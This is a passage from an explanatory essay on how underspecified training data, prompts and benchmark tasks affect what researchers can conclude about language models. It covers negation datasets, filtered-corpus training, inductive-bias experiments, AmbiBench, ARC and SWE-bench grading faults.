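| One, which doesn't affect the word | None | 86.0% | 87.5% |
| Two, neither of which affects the word | None | 81.5% | 99.5% |
| Two, both of which affect the word | None | 91.0% | 8.9% |
| One, which affects the word | Reversed | 5.0% | 100.0% |
| Two, one of which affects the word | Reversed | 5.0% | 100.0% |

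After general training, DeBERTa seems to ignore negation, which gives the right answers in the first four rows and the wrong ones in the last two. Training on MoNLI corrected its answers in the last two rows but ruined them in the fourth. DeBERTa had apparently learned to reverse the entailment whenever one or more negations affect the word. MoNLI's negated sentences don't show what happens when a second negation cancels the first, so they gave it no reason to learn a different rule. The earlier score of 91.0% on double negation isn't evidence that DeBERTa understood it, since ignoring both negations also gives the right answer.

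When She and colleagues added training examples of all six kinds, DeBERTa scored 100% in every row. The failure on double negation was therefore another dataset weakness, and it was found only because someone thought of a rule that the training data still allowed after the first repair.

They also tried putting worked examples in the prompt of InstructGPT, a language model, instead of training it further. The best prompt reached 82% overall, but a program that ignores negation would get two thirds right, and InstructGPT made similar errors. It was nearly perfect on pairs without negation and scored below 50% when only one of two negations mattered.

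The same model did well when asked to finish a story. In one story, Glen is not a fan of learning maths and finds out that his new school requires calculus, and the model has to continue in a way that makes sense. It succeeded on 92% of the stories without examples and on 95% with four. She and colleagues conclude that InstructGPT could reason about negation but struggled with the format of the inference task. The comparison is suggestive, but the stories contain no double negation, and the researchers judged the endings by hand. A failure with examples in the prompt is also weaker evidence than a failure after fine-tuning, because the format of the prompt may cause the failure.

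### Taking evidence out of a corpus

All of these experiments add evidence. With a pretrained language model, a tester often can't tell what evidence was missing, because the training text is enormous or secret. The model may already have seen the cases that the tester assumes are new, as T5 had with "hedgehog". If the text is public and not too large, researchers can remove evidence instead. They search for every example of a pattern, remove them, train a new model from scratch and see what it can still do.

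Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, did this for phrases such as "a beautiful five days". The phrase is odd as well as rare, because English normally has "five beautiful days" and doesn't allow "a days". They searched a public collection of about 100 million words and word pieces, using a pattern based on parts of speech, and found 2,448 examples among 11.5 million utterances. To estimate how many the pattern had missed, they ran a much looser search and checked results by hand. In the final sample, the pattern had caught 17 of 18 examples, and the one it missed seemed to be a typing error.

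They trained small transformers on the text with and without these phrases, repeating other sentences to keep the amount of text the same. To succeed on a test item, a model had to score the correct phrase higher than each of four faulty versions, such as "a five beautiful days" and "beautiful five days". Models trained on the full text succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 47% for models that had seen none of the phrases.

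Misra and Mahowald put chance at 6.25%, treating the four comparisons as independent coin tosses. A better figure is 20%, which is how often a model that ranked the five versions at random would put the correct one first. The result of 47% is still far above that. In case the search had missed some phrases, they also assumed that 300 remained and added enough faulty versions to the training text to outnumber them. Their conclusions did not change.

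The models must have learned about the phrase from something else, possibly sentences such as "a few days is all we need", which also treat a plural as a single unit. When Misra and Mahowald removed these as well, the unseen phrases became 36.5% less likely on average. Removing the same amount of other text had little effect.

Research on how children learn language distinguishes direct from indirect positive evidence. In the definitions that *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (2024) adopts, direct positive evidence is observing speakers use the form itself, which shows that it is grammatical. Indirect positive evidence is other sentences from which the learner has to infer that the form is grammatical. For example, "A few days is all we need" is indirect evidence for "a beautiful five days".

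*Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) calls the removal method filtered-corpus training. One of its examples is a corpus with no subjects that contain a prepositional phrase. The COGS training data has the same gap, which is tested with sentences like "The cake on the table burned". Across the constructions studied, filtering had little effect on the models' judgements of grammaticality. This doesn't conflict with the COGS results, because the filtered-corpus models read large amounts of ordinary text, while the COGS models started from a small artificial dataset and had to produce formulas.

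### Finding the indirect evidence

Misra and Mahowald had to guess which sentences helped, but in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for them without guessing first. They started from work by Abhinav Patil and colleagues, who had removed the direct evidence for fifteen grammatical patterns, one pattern at a time, and found that the effects were generally modest.

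Dai and colleagues used influence functions, which estimate how a model's error on a test would change if one training sentence were missing. The estimate avoids retraining the model for every sentence. For sentence i, it is

change in test error ≈ qᵀH⁻¹gᵢ / N.

Here N is the number of training sentences. The vector gᵢ measures how the error on sentence i changes as each of the model's internal numbers changes, and q measures the same for the test error. The matrix H describes how sharply the training error curves around the finished model. If gᵢ and q point in similar directions, adjustments that help with sentence i also help with the test, so removing the sentence raises the test error. The formula is only approximate for a neural network, so Dai and colleagues checked it by retraining.

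For each pattern, they set aside the direct evidence, took the 60,000 most influential sentences that remained (about 2.5% of the corpus), and trained new models without them. As a control, they removed 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. Without the influential sentences, accuracy on all fifteen patterns fell 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points further than in the control, with a median of about 12. Removing the influential sentences for one pattern usually had almost no effect on the others.

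Some of this evidence is less indirect than its name suggests. One test measures whether a model prefers "this sketch" to "this sketches". The sentence "It is not positioned to compete with those products" counts as indirect evidence for this preference because the filter for this pattern removed only sentences with nouns from the test. But the sentence is still an example of the rule that "this" and "those" agree with their nouns. Whether the model had direct evidence therefore depends on whether we take the target to be a rule about particular nouns or about nouns in general.

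For the five patterns with enough direct examples, removing 60,000 of them did less damage than removing the influential indirect sentences. The comparison is uneven because Dai and colleagues picked the direct examples at random and the indirect ones for their influence. They also didn't check by hand how many direct examples had slipped through the filters. The largest drops mostly came from patterns that the models had barely learned, where removing sentences may only have shifted preferences about the wording of the test.

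The models were very small, with 67 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), yet the check still required 270 retrained models and about 5,700 hours on graphics processors. Repeating it with a leading language model would be too expensive for anyone. Dai and colleagues cite evidence that training data tends to affect small and large models in similar ways, but also evidence that larger models draw on training sentences that share less vocabulary with the test.

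### Can indirect evidence be enough?

Linguists have debated this question about children for decades. English speakers form "Will the dog that can bark sleep?" from "The dog that can bark will sleep" by moving "will", the auxiliary verb of the main clause, to the front. A child might instead learn to move the first auxiliary verb in the sentence, which would produce "Can the dog that bark will sleep?" Simple questions such as "Will the dog sleep?" fit both rules. Sentences that distinguish the two rules are rare in speech to children, yet children learn the right one.

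The argument from the poverty of the stimulus concludes that children must be born with a bias towards the right kind of rule. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) describes the argument in terms that closely match an underspecified target. The input fails to eliminate most of the rival rules a learner could adopt, yet learners reliably reach the right one. Researchers agree that children need some bias, since no learner can generalise without one, but they dispute whether it has to be specific to language.

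In *Large Language Models and the Argument From the Poverty of the Stimulus* (2023; published in *Linguistic Inquiry* in 2026), Lan, Chemla and Katzir note that the argument has a weakness, since it is very hard to tell what the evidence supports. Neural networks seem to offer a way to find out. Other researchers had found that language models respect many of the limits on English questions, which suggests that ordinary text contains enough evidence to learn those limits. Lan and colleagues tested harder cases. In "the book that Ann bought and Ben read", for example, both verbs lack an object, and adding an object to only one of them makes the phrase ungrammatical. According to Yang and colleagues, the models were not sensitive to exceptions of this kind.

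A network's success is more conclusive than its failure. If a network with no special bias towards grammar learns a rule from a body of text, then the text was sufficient for at least one such learner, and learning that rule doesn't require an inborn grammar. If the network fails, the text may still be sufficient for a learner with some other general bias. Lan and colleagues' case is stronger when the network was trained on far more text than any child encounters, because a shortage of text is then less likely to explain the failure. But their case depends on how well the network represents learners without a built-in grammar.

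Yang and colleagues tested four of the classic cases on models trained from scratch on 10 to 50 million words, roughly what a child hears by the age of five. About three quarters of the text was transcribed speech. They removed the direct evidence from one version of the corpus, and in another version they put some of it back at its natural rate. They also trained a 5-gram model for comparison, which predicts each word from the four before it and has no representation of sentence structure. The test measured how often a model preferred a correct sentence to a faulty one, so guessing would score 50%. These are the results for 50 million words.

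| Example of a faulty sentence | Transformer, no direct evidence | Transformer, direct evidence restored | 5-gram model, no direct evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" | 72.2% | 76.2% | 61.4% |
| "Did the man who read the table will leave?" | 53.8% | 54.1% | 56.9% |
| "The boy said the girl likes himself." | 65.1% | 62.1% | 43.1% |
| "Who do you wanna laugh?" | 84.9% | 75.2% | 74.6% |

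Yang and colleagues emphasise that the transformers beat chance on all four without direct evidence. But on the questions in the second row, the transformer got fewer than 54% right and the 5-gram model did better, so neither score is a sign of the structural rule. The first and third rows are better support for the case for indirect evidence, because the transformer scored well above the 5-gram model on both.

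Restoring the direct evidence made no consistent difference. The restored sentences were relevant to the second and third rows, where scores hardly rose or even fell. Missing examples therefore can't fully explain the transformers' poor performance on questions. However, the restored sentences made up only about 0.2% of the text for questions and 0.07% for words like "himself". A fine-tuning experiment like Liu and colleagues' would show whether adding more of them helps. Children appear to learn most of these patterns from less input than the models needed, although the tests for children and models differ too much for an exact comparison.

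Yang and colleagues also gave the test to GPT-5.4, a far larger commercial model, mainly to check the quality of the items. It scored above 90% on all nine sentence types. Since OpenAI has not published the model's training data, nobody outside the company can say how much direct evidence the model needed to score this well.

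## Using ambiguous evidence on purpose to measure a learner's preferences

Researchers sometimes leave the evidence ambiguous on purpose, because a learner that has to choose between two rules reveals its inductive bias. *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (McCoy, Frank and Linzen, 2020) gives the example of a learner who sees a blue triangle and hears that it is a "blick". The learner can then, without making a mistake, go by shape and call a red triangle a blick, or go by colour and call a blue square a blick.

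Researchers train a learner on examples that fit two rules, then test it only on examples where the rules give different answers. The score is the share of answers that follow one of the rules. A score of 0% is as informative as 100%, since either shows a consistent preference, although ordinary marking would treat 0% as total failure. The researchers also have to check that the learner can learn either rule from clear evidence. If it can learn only one, its answers don't show which it prefers.

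### Copying a digit that never changed

In 1998 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus posed a task in which a network receives a five-digit binary number and must output the same number. The network trains on the sixteen even numbers from 0 to 30, which all end in 0 in binary, and is tested on the odd numbers from 1 to 31, which all end in 1. According to *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (Mitchell and Bowers, 2021), Marcus reported that people usually copy the odd numbers without difficulty.

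In *Extrapolation in NLP*, Jeff Mitchell and colleagues (2018) gave the task to a very simple network, in which each output digit is a weighted sum of the five input digits. The network copied the even numbers almost perfectly, but its average squared error on the odd numbers was 0.99.

A little algebra explains the failure. Call the input digits x₁ to x₅. Every network of this type that copies all the even numbers computes

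output = (x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, 0) + x₅ × (a₁, a₂, a₃, a₄, a₅).

In the training data x₅ is always 0, so the five numbers a₁ to a₅ can have any value without affecting the fit. Copying requires a₅ to be 1 and the others to be 0. If all five are 0, the network copies the first four digits and always ends with 0, which fits the training data just as well. That rule has a squared error of 1 on every odd number, summed over the five digits, which is very close to the network's 0.99.

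More training on even numbers would not help. Each training step changes a weight in proportion to the input it multiplies, and the last input is always 0, so the weights on that input stay at their random starting values. When Mitchell and Bowers repeated the experiment a hundred times and rounded each output to 0 or 1, a plain network got 12% of the odd numbers right on average, presumably because the starting values sometimes happened to work.

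Mitchell and colleagues then tried four variants, all of which copied the odd numbers almost perfectly.

| Network | What is different | Error on odd numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Nothing | 0.99 |
| Flipped digits | Represents the digit 1 by the number 0, and the digit 0 by the number 1 | 0.00001 |
| Orthogonal weights | Has to preserve all the information in the input | 0.00004 |
| Convolution | Uses the same weights at every position | 0.00003 |
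| Single number | Turns the five digits into one ordinary number before learning | 0.00001 |

The training examples were the same for every network, but each variant allows fewer rules than the plain network. A convolutional network has to treat the fifth digit the same way as the other four, and the training data determine how it treats those. With flipped digits, the last input is always 1 during training, so the weights on that input do change, and copying is the only weighted sum that fits. The evidence is therefore sufficient for all four variants but not for the plain network.

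Mitchell and colleagues call the flipped version "at best a cheap hack", because it would fail if two digits had stayed constant instead of one. The convolutional version would also work on longer numbers. Both networks score almost perfectly, so the test can't distinguish between their biases.

Marcus used the task to argue that neural networks generalise only between their training examples, not beyond them. Many readers ridiculed it. Mitchell and colleagues concede that the general problem "lacks a well-defined unique solution", but add that it is common in machine learning, since new data often vary in ways the training data did not. The plain network's result supports a narrower claim than Marcus's, that such a network has no preference for treating all positions alike.

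People do have that preference, and Mitchell and Bowers suggest this is because they see the same two digits in every position and notice that each input position corresponds to an output position. Mitchell and Bowers imagine a version without these cues, in which every position has its own arbitrary symbols and the output is in a different order, so that "!h\*7@" might become "8j?:y". They expect that people would also find it much harder to generalise to an unseen symbol then. The plain network always faces the task without these cues, because nothing in its design links the fifth input to the fifth output.

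### Two rules for English questions

The best-known use of this design tests how learners form English questions. Simple questions don't show whether a learner moves the main verb's auxiliary or the first auxiliary in the sentence. McCoy and colleagues trained small networks either to repeat a sentence or to turn it into a question, depending on a marker at the end. In training, the networks only repeated sentences with a clause inside the subject, such as "the newts who don't fly do see my yak". In the test, they had to turn such sentences into questions. For this example, a question starting with "do" follows the main-verb rule, while one starting with "don't" follows the first-auxiliary rule.

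The researchers scored only the first word because most networks made other errors later in the sentence. Scoring whole sentences would have mixed these errors with the networks' choice of rule.

In a second task, the networks put past-tense sentences into the present. In "My zebra by the yaks swam", "swam" becomes "swims" if the verb agrees with its subject and "swim" if it agrees with the nearest noun. Again, the training sentences fitted both rules. The table gives the share of test answers that followed sentence structure rather than word order. SRN, GRU and LSTM are types of recurrent network, and "attention" lets a network use earlier words as it generates its output. Each figure is the median of 100 runs.

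| Network | Questions | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, no attention | 2% | 4% |
| GRU, no attention | 1% | 4% |
| GRU, attention by location | 78% | 0% |
| SRN, attention by content | 64% | 0% |
| Tree-structured GRU | 99% | 94% |

The second task shows that the GRU with attention has no general preference for grammatical structure, although it seems to have one when tested on questions alone. Only the tree-structured network, which combines words along a correct diagram of the sentence, generalised by grammatical structure on both tasks. When McCoy and colleagues gave it a diagram with the same incorrect shape for every sentence, its scores fell to 5% and 7%.

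The researchers also trained the plain GRU and the tree-structured network on examples that supported only one rule. For questions, both networks perfectly learned whichever rule their examples supported, as measured by the first word of the output. For verb agreement, the plain GRU reached 91% on either rule and the tree-structured network reached 99%. The plain GRU's 1% in the table therefore reflects a preference, but a benchmark that reported it as accuracy would make it look like an inability to learn the rule.

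Evidence can also enter such an experiment unnoticed. McCoy and colleagues trained one GRU on both tasks together, with unambiguous questions and ambiguous verb agreement. After they added auxiliaries such as "do" to the agreement sentences, the network made the verb agree with the subject 99% of the time. They think the network learned this from the question data, rather than by carrying a preference for structure from one task to the other. The question data included sentences such as "my zebras by the yak do read", in which the verb agrees with "zebras" and not with "yak".

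A single run is weak evidence about a type of network. SRNs with content-based attention followed the main-verb rule from 17% to 90% of the time, although they differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training examples. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained 80 transformers in each of several settings, and their scores for following sentence structure formed two clusters. If half the networks follow one rule and half follow the other, an average of 50% describes none of them. The training questions in that study always fitted both rules, and the researchers varied how many of the other sentences favoured each rule. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) also traces such unstable results to the training data.

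*Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) applied the design to transformers trained from scratch and found that they follow word order. *Coloring the Blank Slate* (2022) found that pretrained models instead form questions by the main-verb rule after training on ambiguous examples. It also searched 118 million English sentences from the pretraining data of one model, mT5, for examples that could have taught the rule directly. The search found statements followed by the matching question, but every such pair also fitted the first-auxiliary rule. It covered only a sample, and a question such as "Will the dog that can bark sleep?" is evidence for the main-verb rule even without a matching statement before it. Still, the result suggests that pretraining can change a model's preferences without supplying many direct examples. The kind of text may matter too, since *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023)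 trained networks on speech to children and concluded that the words alone may not contain enough cues for a learner with no bias towards structure.

### How much text it takes to acquire a preference

*Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) measured how a model's preferences change with more pretraining data. Its Mixed Signals Generalization Set (MSGS) pairs each of four grammatical features with each of five surface features, making 20 ambiguous tasks. In one task, every training sentence labelled 1 has a main verb in the "-ing" form and contains the word "the", while sentences labelled 0 have neither. The test sentences have one feature without the other.

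The score is the correlation between the model's answers and the grammatical rule. The score is 1 if the model always follows the rule, −1 if it always follows the surface feature, and 0 if it favours neither. A model that follows the rule on three quarters of the sentences, equally often for both labels, scores 0.5.

Warstadt and colleagues pretrained twelve versions of RoBERTa on between one million and one billion words, and also tested the public version, which was trained on about 30 billion. They first gave every model nine unambiguous tasks, one for each feature, and left out the results of any that failed. Most models passed, even after little pretraining. On the ambiguous tasks, only the public version showed a fairly consistent preference for grammar, and it still often followed the surface rule. The models therefore learned to recognise the grammatical features with much less pretraining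 than it took for them to prefer using those features.

The researchers then replaced up to 1% of the training sentences with disambiguating ones, as in the inoculation experiments. This shows how strong a preference is, because two models that both follow the surface rule may need different amounts of evidence to switch. The models pretrained on a billion words switched to the grammatical rule when 0.1% to 0.3% of the sentences were disambiguating. Those pretrained on 10 or 100 million words needed 0.3% to 1%, and those pretrained on one million never fully switched.

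The choice also depended on the surface feature. The models rarely classified sentences by length, but they strongly preferred to classify them by whether they were in title case, with a capital on each word. This preference isn't an error, because nothing in the training data favours the grammatical rule, and someone who wants to separate headlines from ordinary sentences would prefer the title-case rule. Warstadt and colleagues consider grammatical preferences more helpful for most language applications, which is a judgement about what models are for.

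The BabyLM competition, for models trained on small amounts of text, later included eleven MSGS tasks in its evaluation. *Mini Minds* (2023) reports that its small models scored above 0.9 on all but one of the unambiguous tasks, and lower on the ambiguous ones. Most of these lower scores do not reflect a lack of grammatical knowledge, but they would appear to in a table of results that left out the unambiguous tasks.

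### Ambiguous examples in a prompt

A prompt usually contains only a few examples, so they often fit several rules. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) used this ambiguity to compare language models with people. In its benchmark, AmbiBench, the solver labels each sentence X or Y, and either of two features could determine the label. "The duck is in the canyon", for example, mentions both an animal and an outdoor location.

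In the first experiment, solvers saw one example of each label, so they couldn't tell from the examples which feature mattered. When the instruction didn't name the feature, people and many models scored about 50%, the rate expected from guessing. But when the target was whether the sentence contained a negation, and the rival feature was a proper noun, people scored 100%. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that negation stands out to people but not to models. The same preference would have counted as a mistake if the tester had meant the proper noun.

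When the instruction named the feature, people were perfect on all but one of the six tasks. Two large GPT-3 models that OpenAI had trained with human feedback came close, and the other models did much worse. Their failures are better evidence of a weakness, because the instruction had removed the ambiguity. (Instructions that leave out details raise further problems, which the next section covers.)

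In the second experiment, solvers had to work out which feature mattered from up to twenty examples. Tamkin and colleagues compared them with an ideal learner, which guesses until the examples show which feature matters and then makes no mistakes. If the two features vary independently, each example after the first has an even chance of showing this, so the task is still ambiguous in one case out of 16 after five examples and in about one out of 500,000 after twenty. All the models did much worse than the ideal learner, so ambiguity can't explain all of their errors. The best model still did better than the people, so the people also made many avoidable errors.

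Tamkin and colleagues also fine-tuned models on prompts with ambiguous examples. This greatly improved the models' results on other ambiguous tasks, while fine-tuning on unambiguous prompts did not. A model can apparently learn to look for the example that separates two rules, but only if its training includes cases where it has to.

Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, looked for preferences in more realistic text. One prompt contained sixteen reviews, with positive film reviews labelled 1 and negative restaurant reviews labelled 0, so the labels could stand for either sentiment or subject. The test used only reviews on which these two rules disagree, such as a positive review of a restaurant. For each rule, Si and colleagues calculated the share of test answers that matched it. Because there are only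 two labels, each answer matches exactly one rule, and the two shares add up to 100%.

When classifying reviews, two versions of GPT-3 strongly preferred sentiment to features such as length or the final punctuation mark. On tasks with pairs of texts, the original version, Davinci, tended to follow surface features, such as whether the texts shared words. The instruction-trained version, Text-Davinci-002, preferred the rule the dataset's designers intended. When comments could be sorted by toxicity or by other features, neither version had a clear preference.

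Si and colleagues then tried to steer the models towards the less obvious feature in each pair. The table shows how often the models followed that feature, averaged over datasets.

| Prompt | Davinci | Text-Davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous examples only | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| Label words that name the feature, such as "short" and "long" | 62.5% | 54.9% |
| An instruction to use the feature | 44.5% | 54.7% |
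| An explanation after each example | 61.2% | 64.3% |
| Some disambiguating examples | 65.5% | 51.6% |

The first row measures preference, so no figure in it is a failure. In the last row, the prompt contained examples that only one of the two rules could explain, yet Text-Davinci-002 followed that rule barely more than half the time. This counts against the model, because the examples were sufficient to choose between those two rules. The instruction should also have made the intended rule clear, but it had no useful effect on Davinci. Adding disambiguating examples to a prompt therefore makes a test fair, but the model may still not use them.

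These models are now several generations old. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) ran a related experiment on two more recent Qwen models. The models had to infer the relation between a country and a sport, or between a company and a person, from two, four or eight examples. If someone both founded a company and runs it, for instance, that pair doesn't show which relation the tester means. The test questions were the same whether or not the examples were ambiguous. Both models did better with examples that identified the relation, and the advantage generally grew with the number of examples. A tester who used only the ambiguous examples would have underestimated the models.

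### Learners that succeed without enough evidence

Relational matching is the hardest case for the fairness standard. It is the task in the Stanford lecture that children and crows solve without enough evidence. People rarely have enough evidence to rule out every alternative, and they usually guess well. A critic could therefore say that, under this standard, machines don't have to show one of the most useful parts of intelligence. If testers only set fair tests, they won't find out whether a machine can guess as well as a child.

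One reply is that the children and animals have had more evidence than the experiment provides. Geiger and colleagues, in their paper on "same" and "different", review animal studies that support this. In one experiment, chimpanzees that had learned to judge whether two objects were the same could then match pairs by sameness, but chimpanzees without that training could not. Crows also succeeded after training on simpler tasks. Other animals have needed hundreds to tens of thousands of trials before they could apply "same" and "different" to new objects.

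To test the idea, the researchers first trained a small network to tell whether two objects were the same. They then gave it two pairs of objects to classify as alike, if both pairs matched or neither did, or as different. The network applied what it had learned to the first pair, to the second pair, and then to the two results. It did better than chance with no training on pairs of pairs and was nearly perfect within 2,000 examples, while a network without the earlier training needed more than 20,000.

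This supports the reply only in part. A network can do better than chance without solving the task, and before the extra examples this one was much worse at recognising pairs that were alike than pairs that weren't. Geiger and colleagues also arranged the three comparisons by hand, so the network never had to discover that it should compare the results of two comparisons, which was the part of the task that the earlier training left open. They acknowledge that they can't explain how a learner would combine the steps by itself.

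We also risk using prior experience to explain every success. Geiger and colleagues cite evidence that even newborns are sensitive to sameness, which leaves little time for learning. They suggest that evolution may partly explain this sensitivity, but an inherited preference is an inductive bias, which is what the critic said machines might lack. Supporting the reply therefore requires experiments like the one with chimpanzees, which compare learners with and without a particular experience.

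Another reply is to make the test measure whether a learner shares human preferences. This is fair if the tester says so and checks what people actually do. In AmbiBench, the tester could define the target as whichever feature people notice first. People scored perfectly on negation, so negation would be the correct answer. A model that chose the proper noun would fail, but this would show only that it doesn't choose as people do.

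### Human agreement as the standard in ARC

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet introduced in 2019, is the best-known test of this kind. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. A few pairs can't rule out every alternative rule, so Chollet stated in advance what kinds of rule a solver should consider. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) lists these assumptions, which Chollet calls priors. They include the ideas of objects, number and basic geometry, and a preference for simple combinations of these. Chollet wanted the priors to be close to those people are born with, and said that ARC allows "fair general intelligence comparisons between AI systems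 and humans".

Stating the priors declares a hypothesis class and addresses the problem of "grue"-like rules, but it is much less exact than listing the rules. Nobody can list every simple rule about objects, so nobody can prove that only one fits a task. ARC instead relies on people agreeing about the answer.

Reported human success rates on the first version of the benchmark, ARC-AGI-1, vary widely. *Watson & Holmes* (2026) gives 98%, while Beger and colleagues cite a later study in which people averaged 64% on the public evaluation set. For the second version, ARC-AGI-2, the designers used large-scale testing to make sure that people could solve the tasks in each part of the benchmark.

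A success rate doesn't show whether a task is ambiguous. If a third of people fail, they have probably made slips if their answers all differ, but have probably found another reasonable rule if they all give the same wrong answer. Researchers could check this with the H-ARC dataset, which contains the wrong answers that people gave, on average about eight for each task that has any.

Models have made rapid progress on ARC-AGI-1. In late 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% with a low compute setting and 88% with a high one. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) describes the benchmark as nearly saturated. If the aim is to measure human-like reasoning, it matters whether models use the same rules as people to reach these answers.

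In 2025, Beger and colleagues asked three models to solve tasks from ConceptARC and state the rule they used for each. ConceptARC has 480 fairly simple tasks built around 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside". People who saw the grids as pictures got 73% of the answers right. When the grids were written as tables of numbers, o3 scored 77% at its medium setting, Gemini 2.5 Pro 66% and Claude Sonnet 4 60%. The researchers then sorted the rules by hand into those that captured the intended idea, those that fitted the examples in an unintended way, and those that did not fit the examples.

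In one task, the solver must remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the objects by size, break ties by the number that stood for each colour, and remove the first two. This rule fitted all the examples but gave a wrong answer on the test grid. In another task, the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude took the colours that occurred least often and chose the one with the second-lowest colour number, which happened to be correct.

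Both rules use the order of the colour numbers, which people never saw because they were shown coloured squares. The models and the people therefore had different evidence, and the tables of numbers allowed rival rules that the pictures did not. A tester could detect such rules by renumbering the colours and asking again, since a model that relies on the order of the numbers may then choose a different colour.

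The best models stated the intended rule considerably less often than people did, so their scores overstated how human-like their reasoning was. Their scores fell sharply on pictures, and none exceeded 30% even with programming tools. Yet many of the rules they stated for pictures were the intended ones, so these low scores understated what the models had worked out. The comparison with people is incomplete because the earlier study collected people's rules only for tasks they solved. A stated rule may also differ from the process that produced the answer, although the two matched in over 90% of the cases examined.

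*PotARCin* tests models' understanding of the rules more directly, using the 400 training tasks of ARC-AGI-1. A model must write a program for the rule, judge whether new pairs of grids follow it, create a new pair, repair a faulty pair, and work backwards from an output to an input. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 got 84% to 89% of the ordinary ARC answers right. The five models in the study passed all five new tests on only 21% to 58% of the tasks.

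Some of this drop is arithmetic, since a model that passed each of five independent tests 85% of the time would pass all five only 44% of the time. Chance also contributes. GPT-5.4 passed 185 tasks in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 in both.

Ambiguity may account for some of the rest. Beger and colleagues call ARC tasks "generally underspecified" and give an example in which each row of a three-by-three grid has one grey cell, whose position determines the row's new colour. Another researcher's program extends this rule to wider grids by dividing each row into three regions. The program also fits the examples, but Beger and colleagues think a solver would have little reason to infer the extended rule. They therefore prefer test cases that resemble the original examples. They also admit that a pair they mark as faulty may fit another rule that explains the examples, so a model that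 disagrees with them could be reasoning correctly.

Ambiguity is a less likely explanation for another of their results. Even when a model had written a correct program for the rule, its answers in the other tests often contradicted the program. The model had found the intended rule but did not apply it consistently.

Many models have probably trained on the public ARC tasks, so Beger and colleagues also made 50 new ones. The models passed all five tests on these only 1% to 8% of the time. A task was kept if at least one of two or three colleagues other than its author gave the intended answer. This shows that a person can find the rule, but it is weak evidence that people agree on it, because a task could be kept even if two of the three people answered differently.

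## Tasks set by a prompt or a written specification

Most tests of current language models involve no training for the test. The model gets a prompt, which may contain examples that fit several rules, but the tester usually relies on a written instruction. The model can also use whatever is within its reach while it works, such as the files of a software project, and whatever it remembers from earlier training. The test is fair if the instruction and the accessible context together settle everything that the grader checks. (The grader is the person or program that marks the answer.)

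In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, Richter and Papadakis (2026) formalise this for programming tasks. A description d allows a set of programs I(d), each a feasible interpretation of d. The description is underspecified if the set contains programs that behave differently from the intended one. The set is like the version space, but its members are readings of a text rather than rules that fit examples. Nobody can list every reading of an ordinary English sentence, so testers have to find the rival readings in other ways.

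A task can go wrong in four ways.

| Fault | Example | Why a good solver may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Several valid readings | Find the largest value in a list that mixes whole numbers, fractions and text | The tester means the largest whole number, but the largest number of any kind is just as good a reading |
| Missing information | Work out a total price when the price of one item is absent | The solver can only guess the missing price |
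| A grader stricter than the instruction | The grader looks for a function name that the task never mentions | A working program with another name fails |
| No solution | Carry six pairs of people across a river in a boat that is too small | No answer can pass |

The first row is a real task from MBPP, a widely used set of short Python exercises. Richter and Papadakis found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 always returned the largest number, even if it was a fraction, but the exercise's tests required the largest whole number.

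The tester can fix the first fault by adding a phrase, and the second by supplying the missing fact or letting the model ask for it. If the grader is too strict, the tester can relax it or add its requirements to the instruction. The tester has to remove a task with no solution, unless the grader accepts "this can't be done" as an answer.

### From a bug report to a hidden test

SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, tests whether models can repair software. Each task comes from an issue, a problem that someone reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects and a developer later fixed. The model receives the text of the issue and the project's files as they were before the fix. It never sees the tests used to check its repair. The repair passes only if the tests written for the fix succeed and the older tests for the rest of the software still do.

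One task concerns pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs. A user reported that pyreverse ignores type hints, notes that state what kind of value a variable holds. In the user's example, a variable `a` has the hint `str`, and the user wants the diagram to show "something like" `a : String`.

Suppose a model makes pyreverse show the type and puts the new code in a function called `read_hint`. This resolves the issue. But the developer who wrote the original fix called the corresponding function `get_annotation`, and the hidden test file begins by importing a function with that name. Python can't find one, so the file fails with an error before it checks any diagrams. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives this task as an example of tests that reject working fixes.

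Whether the task is fair depends on whether anything the model could read determined the function's name. The issue doesn't mention the name, and the function didn't exist yet. The project's conventions might suggest a name of that style, but many other names would fit them too. A failure with this error message is therefore no evidence about whether the model can repair pyreverse. The issue is also imprecise about the output, since the hint is `str` but the requested label is `String`. The words "something like" suggest that either would do, so a grader that accepted only one would add another undisclosed requirement.

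In a second task, from the mathematics package SymPy, the tests check behaviour that the task description leaves out. One function looks for whole numbers x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. It misses the solution x = 0 when a is a multiple of p, and the description covers only this problem. The developer's original patch also fixed two other problems in the function, and the hidden tests check all three. According to OpenAI, models often fix the described problem correctly but fail the tests for the other two.

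### OpenAI's two audits

In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove such tasks from SWE-bench. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks from the benchmark, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, including the pyreverse and SymPy tasks. By early 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the tasks.

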